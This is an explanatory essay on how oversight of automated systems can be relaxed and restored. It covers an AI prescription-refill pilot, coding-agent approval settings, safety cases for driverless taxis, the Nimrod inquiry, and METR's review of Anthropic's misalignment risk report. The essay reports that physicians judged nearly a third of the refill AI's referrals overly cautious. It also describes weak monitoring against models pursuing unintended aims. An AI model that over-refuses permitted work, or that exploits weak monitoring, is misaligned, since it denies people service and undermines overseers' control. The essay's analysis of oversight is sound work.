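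Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. In 97% of cases, either the first or a second physician found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The 91% agreement rate is below Legion's pass mark, but the two trials cover different drugs.

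Even with perfect agreement on 250 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.2%. A dangerous error that affects one patient in 2,000 would have a 54% chance of not appearing among the first 1,250 patients. An overall agreement rate can also give a needless referral the same weight as a missed drug interaction.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the trial be suspended. They argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, for example to check for side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. That is a good defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, when a patient may take the drug before anyone notices a mistake.

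Doctronic's trial was still in its first phase after about seven months. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four such trials as of October.

#### Coding agents

Users of coding agents can often choose whether the agent asks before running each command or runs them all without asking. They can relax this setting without showing that the agent has met any standard. Bengio and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's 2026 usage data suggests that experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Agents ask for input more often as tasks become more complex.

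Experienced users may therefore be moving from approving actions to watching for trouble. This is reasonable when they can easily restore an earlier version of the code, but less so when the agent can delete a live database. Familiarity with an agent is also weak evidence that it is safe, because a user can approve hundreds of harmless commands without learning how the agent handles a dangerous one.

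Developers can also change supervision for many users at once, as Anthropic did when it made its automated check the default in Claude Code. Some developers set different rules for different actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as e-mail, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

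| Scheme | What triggers a step | Who decides | How oversight returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | The company's application | State agencies | The state suspends the permit |
| Doctronic in Utah | A number of reviewed patients, and benchmarks without pass marks | The state | The state changes or ends the agreement |
| Coding agents | The user's preference or a new default | The user or the developer | The user changes the setting |

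### Restoring oversight

A company should decide what would make it restore supervision before it removes any. For the records agent, clerks might resume approving changes if:

- the agent makes an irreversible error, or a monitor stops one at the last moment
- the error rate in a random sample exceeds a set limit
- the developer updates the model, or the company gives the agent a new tool
- the incoming records change, for example because the company buys a rival
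- the monitor or the random checks stop working.

The company may not control updates to an agent. Alenezi notes that providers may change the underlying model and that the data an agent receives can drift, so an agent needs permanent monitoring. After such a change, the company could require a new supervised period before relaxing approvals again.

Random checks can take a while to reveal a problem. If clerks review 1% of changes, the agent makes about 100 harmful changes for each one that enters the sample. At 72,000 changes a day, 200 of every million harmful, it takes about a week for one to enter the sample. In the last phase of Doctronic's trial, there would be 10 to 20 wrong renewals for each one that physicians sampled. Companies should therefore check a larger share of actions just after they reduce oversight or update the agent, and should always check a larger share of actions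 that are hard to undo.

The company also needs enough trained people to resume the work. Ten clerks who spend a minute on each change can review about 4,800 in an eight-hour day. If the agent has since sped up to 72,000 changes a day, the company would need 150 clerks to review them, or would have to slow the agent to a fifteenth of its speed. If the company has let the clerks go, it may have to stop the agent.

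## Safety cases and independent assessment

A taxi company that wants to remove its safety drivers may have a crash record from millions of miles, results from a billion simulated runs, a proof about its runtime monitor and extensive analysis of the brakes. It can't add these up or average them, because each is evidence about something different. For example, the proof doesn't show how often cyclists swerve, and the crash record doesn't cover next month's software.

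A safety case is an argument that connects evidence to a claim about the whole system. It divides that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support directly, and explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. In a report on automated vehicles, the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) wrote that a safety case must contain this explanation as well as the evidence. Without it, a reader could check every test result and still not notice that one kind of evidence was missing.

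### A small safety case for the taxi

Suppose the company claims that in one mapped district, at up to 30 miles an hour and in dry weather or moderate rain, its driverless taxi causes no more serious injuries per mile than competent and careful drivers would. Five sub-claims might support this (the evidence is invented):

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
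| The taxi copes with the dangerous situations on the developer's list | 3,000 staged and simulated swerves without a crash, and similar results for the other situations | The cyclists in the tests behave like real ones | Cyclists in this district swerve later or more sharply |
| Dangerous situations missing from the list are rare | 3 million supervised miles without meeting one | The safety drivers did not avoid difficult places | They took over before every awkward junction |
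| The taxi reaches a safe stop when a part fails or the weather exceeds its limits | Tests with deliberately broken parts, and a proof about the monitor | The taxi recognises what has happened | The software misreads a collision, as Cruise's did |
| The steering and brakes hardly ever fail completely | ASIL D analysis and the components' failure records | The two steering computers fail independently | Both depend on a connector that corrodes |
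| The company notices when any of this stops being true | An audit of its incident reports and update process | Staff report problems | An update changes a feature that nobody retests |

The company needs all five sub-claims to be true, so excellent evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. Doubts also add up, so an assessor who is 95% confident in each sub-claim could have as much as 25% doubt that all five are true. To guarantee 95% confidence in all five, the assessor would need 99% confidence in each.

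Even if an assessor accepts every row of the table, the top claim might not follow. None of the five covers a hacker who takes control of the taxi, or a passenger who opens a door in front of a cyclist.

Different kinds of evidence within a row can support each other. Simulation can cover far more swerves than track tests, and track tests show whether the simulated brakes are realistic. But if the testers use the same list of situations for both, they will miss the same situations in both.

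The company can answer a doubt by adding evidence or narrowing the claim. If safety drivers kept taking over at one junction, the company could replay those moments in simulation or keep the taxi away from that junction.

### York's guidance, stage by stage

The SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, provides reusable outlines for arguments like this one. It divides the top claim into one claim that the system is safe enough within the operating conditions its developer has defined and another that it remains safe enough outside them. A developer could easily forget the second claim, because the system is not supposed to operate outside those conditions.

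SACE then has eight stages. The examples here are invented:

| Stage | What the developer does | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system does by itself, in what conditions, and which scenarios it will meet there | The taxi and a pedestrian approach the same crossing |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Looks for combinations of a scenario, a state of the surroundings and a decision that could cause harm | Low sun blinds the camera and the taxi decides to keep its speed |
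| 3. Safe operating concept | Specifies how the system must behave to avoid that harm | Slow to 10 miles an hour before any crossing it can't see clearly |
| 4. Safety requirements | Turns the concept into requirements for each part, and checks that they keep its meaning | The software must recognise a blinded camera within a fifth of a second |
| 5. Design | Chooses a design and justifies it against the requirements | Radar backs up the camera |
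| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangers that the design itself has introduced | The jet that cleans the camera blocks its view for half a second |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Shows that the system recognises the edge of its conditions, crosses it safely and has a plan beyond it | Rain turns to snow on a bridge with nowhere to stop |
| 8. Verification | Chooses tests, explains why they are suitable, and runs them | Track tests at sunrise |

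Like ISO 21448, the second stage covers harm with nothing broken. The developer has to name the decision that makes each situation dangerous.

At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a section of the argument. A discovery can also send the developer back to an earlier stage. The cleaning jet would do this because it creates a new hazardous scenario. The developer has to justify the lists as well as the claims based on them. Showing that the taxi handles 200 hazardous scenarios isn't enough without a reason to think the list is nearly complete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no one can fully specify the scenarios on a city street, and suggest checking the list against what similar vehicles have met in use.

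Version 1.1 of SACE, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. SACE still covers only the work done before deployment, and it applies to one system at a time, so it does little to address a fault that strands a thousand taxis. It also leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others, so two companies could both follow it carefully and deploy taxis with very different crash rates.

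### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, was first published in 2020. Koopman led its drafting. It also requires a safety case, but while SACE outlines the argument, UL 4600 has long lists of topics and common mistakes that the argument must address. Developers may find hazards on these lists that they had never considered, such as passengers opening doors into traffic.

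The standard also requires the safety case to be checked during everyday use with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. Suppose the company claims that its taxi comes within a metre of a cyclist no more than once in every 10,000 passes. If the logs show 10 such close passes in 10,000, the claim is false and the company has to repair the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

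UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, but the assessor may work for the same company as the development team, as long as that team has no control over the result. Like SACE, the standard sets no acceptable crash rate.

### The UN rules of June 2026

SACE is guidance and UL 4600 is a voluntary standard, but the UN's vehicle-rules forum made the safety case part of international regulation on 24 June 2026, when it adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. These two versions of the rules set the "competent and careful" driver as the benchmark for automated driving. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that manufacturers have to combine several kinds of evidence because no single validation method is sufficient.

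A manufacturer seeking approval for the taxi would have to provide the following:

- **A safety management system.** This is the set of procedures by which the company finds and controls risks throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors examine it, and Sandhu and colleagues note that the duties reach suppliers and software developers as well.
- **A safety case.** It must contain claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).
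- **Test results from simulation, tracks and roads.** A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would make manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and where its limits lie. Authorities may also run tests of their own to confirm the results.
- **Monitoring and reports after sale.** The manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Collisions count, and so do emergency manoeuvres, cyberattacks and driving outside the operational design domain.

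The vehicle must also record data for investigators, and someone must be able to switch off its automated driving remotely and keep it off until the manufacturer is authorized to restore it.

Who checks all this depends on the country. Under Regulation No. 185, one country's authority examines the evidence and the other participating countries recognise its approval. In the US and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries using the global technical regulation are expected to start putting it into national law, or to tell the UN in writing if they can't adopt it.

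### Cars that keep learning

Sandhu and colleagues list a "prohibition on self-modifying AI" among the requirements, but under that heading they write only that the framework "assumes" the software will not learn inside the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. "Prohibition" is too strong a word for this. An authority could refuse a car that broke a ban on such learning, but with only an assumption in place, the car may violate no particular requirement, even though its safety case would no longer describe it.

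Developers can still collect data from their fleets, retrain the software and send out a new version. Under the forum's earlier recommendations, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), such an update should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. A taxi that changed its own software after each encounter with a cyclist would in effect install an unreviewed update several times an hour.

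### Why regulators preferred an argument to a test

Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, also supported performance-based requirements over detailed prescriptions.

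A pass/fail test suits a seat belt, which does one job in conditions a laboratory can reproduce, but a driverless taxi meets more situations than any list of tests could contain. If the taxi passes 50 track tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that it would fail fewer than about 6% of similar tests. Even that estimate is invalid if the developer knew the tests in advance and tuned the software to them.

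The disadvantage of a safety case is that two authorities can read it and disagree, whereas two laboratories testing the strength of the same seat belt should get the same result. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer might take its case to the more lenient authority and then sell the car in both countries.

### What remains to be settled

Several gaps in the rules were on the agenda within months of the vote. Papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs show that the UK has found some requirements that the rules don't say how to assess, and some assessments that don't correspond to any requirement. Countries are also discussing what a car should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive, which was part of Waymo's trouble in the San Francisco power cut. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole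 fleet.

End-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to steer, may be the hardest of these problems. Japan's paper on the subject lists concerns that engineers cannot see how such a model reaches its decisions, may be unable to reproduce them, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. These systems also fit badly with a safety case that proceeds part by part, because they may have no separate parts to test. With an older design, the developer can present one set of evidence that the taxi detects pedestrians and another that it brakes for them.

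A working group on amendments is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and must deliver its final drafts by January 2029. In March 2027, the forum expects to adopt guidance on interpreting the rules, probably several weeks after Regulation No. 185 takes effect.

Some critics accept safety cases but doubt that anyone will check them properly. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also asked for objective criteria for judging whether a car matches a careful driver, and for crash reports that include the miles driven. The warning about evaluation applies mainly to countries like the US, where NHTSA does most of its enforcement after vehicles are on the road.

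The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, regards the UN rules on automated driving as a beginning and expects experience on the road to be their true test (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). This is reasonable, but it makes honest reporting after approval as important as the approval itself.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct.

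The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

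The people involved in the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they already held. Long service is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, the rule of three would support only a rate of fatal fires below 1 in 100,000 hours. That upper bound is 10,000 times higher than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

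People who write safety cases tend to find evidence that the system is safe, because that is what they set out to show and their employer usually wants to sell the system. Leveson made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that they start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

Numbers can make a weak argument look stronger. In the earlier airliner example, nearly all the risk on the first flight came from the chance that the assessment was wrong. A safety case that estimates one death per billion miles may leave out that chance. Researchers have proposed formulas that combine such doubts into a single confidence score. Graydon and Holloway of NASA showed in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) that these formulas can produce implausible results, and they recommended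 further validation before anyone relies on them. Simple arithmetic like that in the airliner example is still useful for showing how much a doubt matters, as long as readers understand that the 10% is an assumption and not a measurement.

### Looking for reasons to reject the claim

One remedy is to make doubts part of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend deliberately searching for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. The last column of the taxi's table lists five. The developer records each one, then refutes it with evidence, changes the system, or states that some doubt remains.

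For the Nimrod, an obvious defeater would have been that fuel could reach the hot duct. To refute it, an engineer would have had to find out how often the aircraft leaked fuel and where the fuel went, and could not have relied on its 30 years of flying.

The search for doubts can also become paperwork if the authors choose ones they can easily dismiss, so someone else has to raise some of them. That person needs access to the raw evidence, enough time to read it, and a job that doesn't depend on the answer. QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser but didn't do the reading that the role required.

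A drawback of independent assessment is that outsiders know the system less well. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and "home-grown", meaning written by the people who knew the aircraft rather than by consultants. This is compatible with outside review if insiders write the case and outsiders look for flaws in it.

Before relying on an assessor's approval, a regulator could also measure how well the assessor finds flaws, using the method Srivastava proposes for people who review an AI system's output. The regulator could plant 10 flaws in a copy of an old safety case and count how many the assessor finds. An assessor who found six would have a probability of failure on demand of about 0.4.

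### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable AI models have started to publish arguments that resemble safety cases. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR, the evaluator that measures time horizons, examined the argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

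METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The difference matters because the two kinds of support last for different lengths of time. A taxi restricted to walking pace is fairly safe even if its software is poor, but that argument fails as soon as the company raises the speed limit. Similarly, if AI models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, so a conclusion based on the limits of July's models may not hold for the next ones.

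METR was also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. A check that nearly always comes out clean provides very little evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a check would come out clean 90% of the time even if the risk were high. A clean result should lower the assessor's estimate only to about 18%.

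METR saw examples that Anthropic left out of the published report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside assessors more access in late 2026. Anthropic set out its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

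| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

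These terms fix some of what went wrong with the Nimrod, because an assessor with an employee's access can look at incident records instead of relying on a summary. An agreed scope gives weaker protection, because if it covers how a model behaves in tests but not how the company monitors it in use, the assessor may never learn that the monitoring is poor.

Redactions can also remove facts that readers need to judge the conclusion. One safeguard would be to let assessors state whether the hidden material strengthens or weakens the developer's claim, as METR in effect did with Anthropic's monitoring. Delays matter most around a release. If a company asks for a two-month delay and launches the model after one, the review will appear too late for anyone deciding at launch whether to use it.

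Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, just as an authority applying Regulation No. 185 can refuse to approve a car. METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company. An assessor who finds a serious problem at an AI company can publish a warning, but the company decides whether to release the model.
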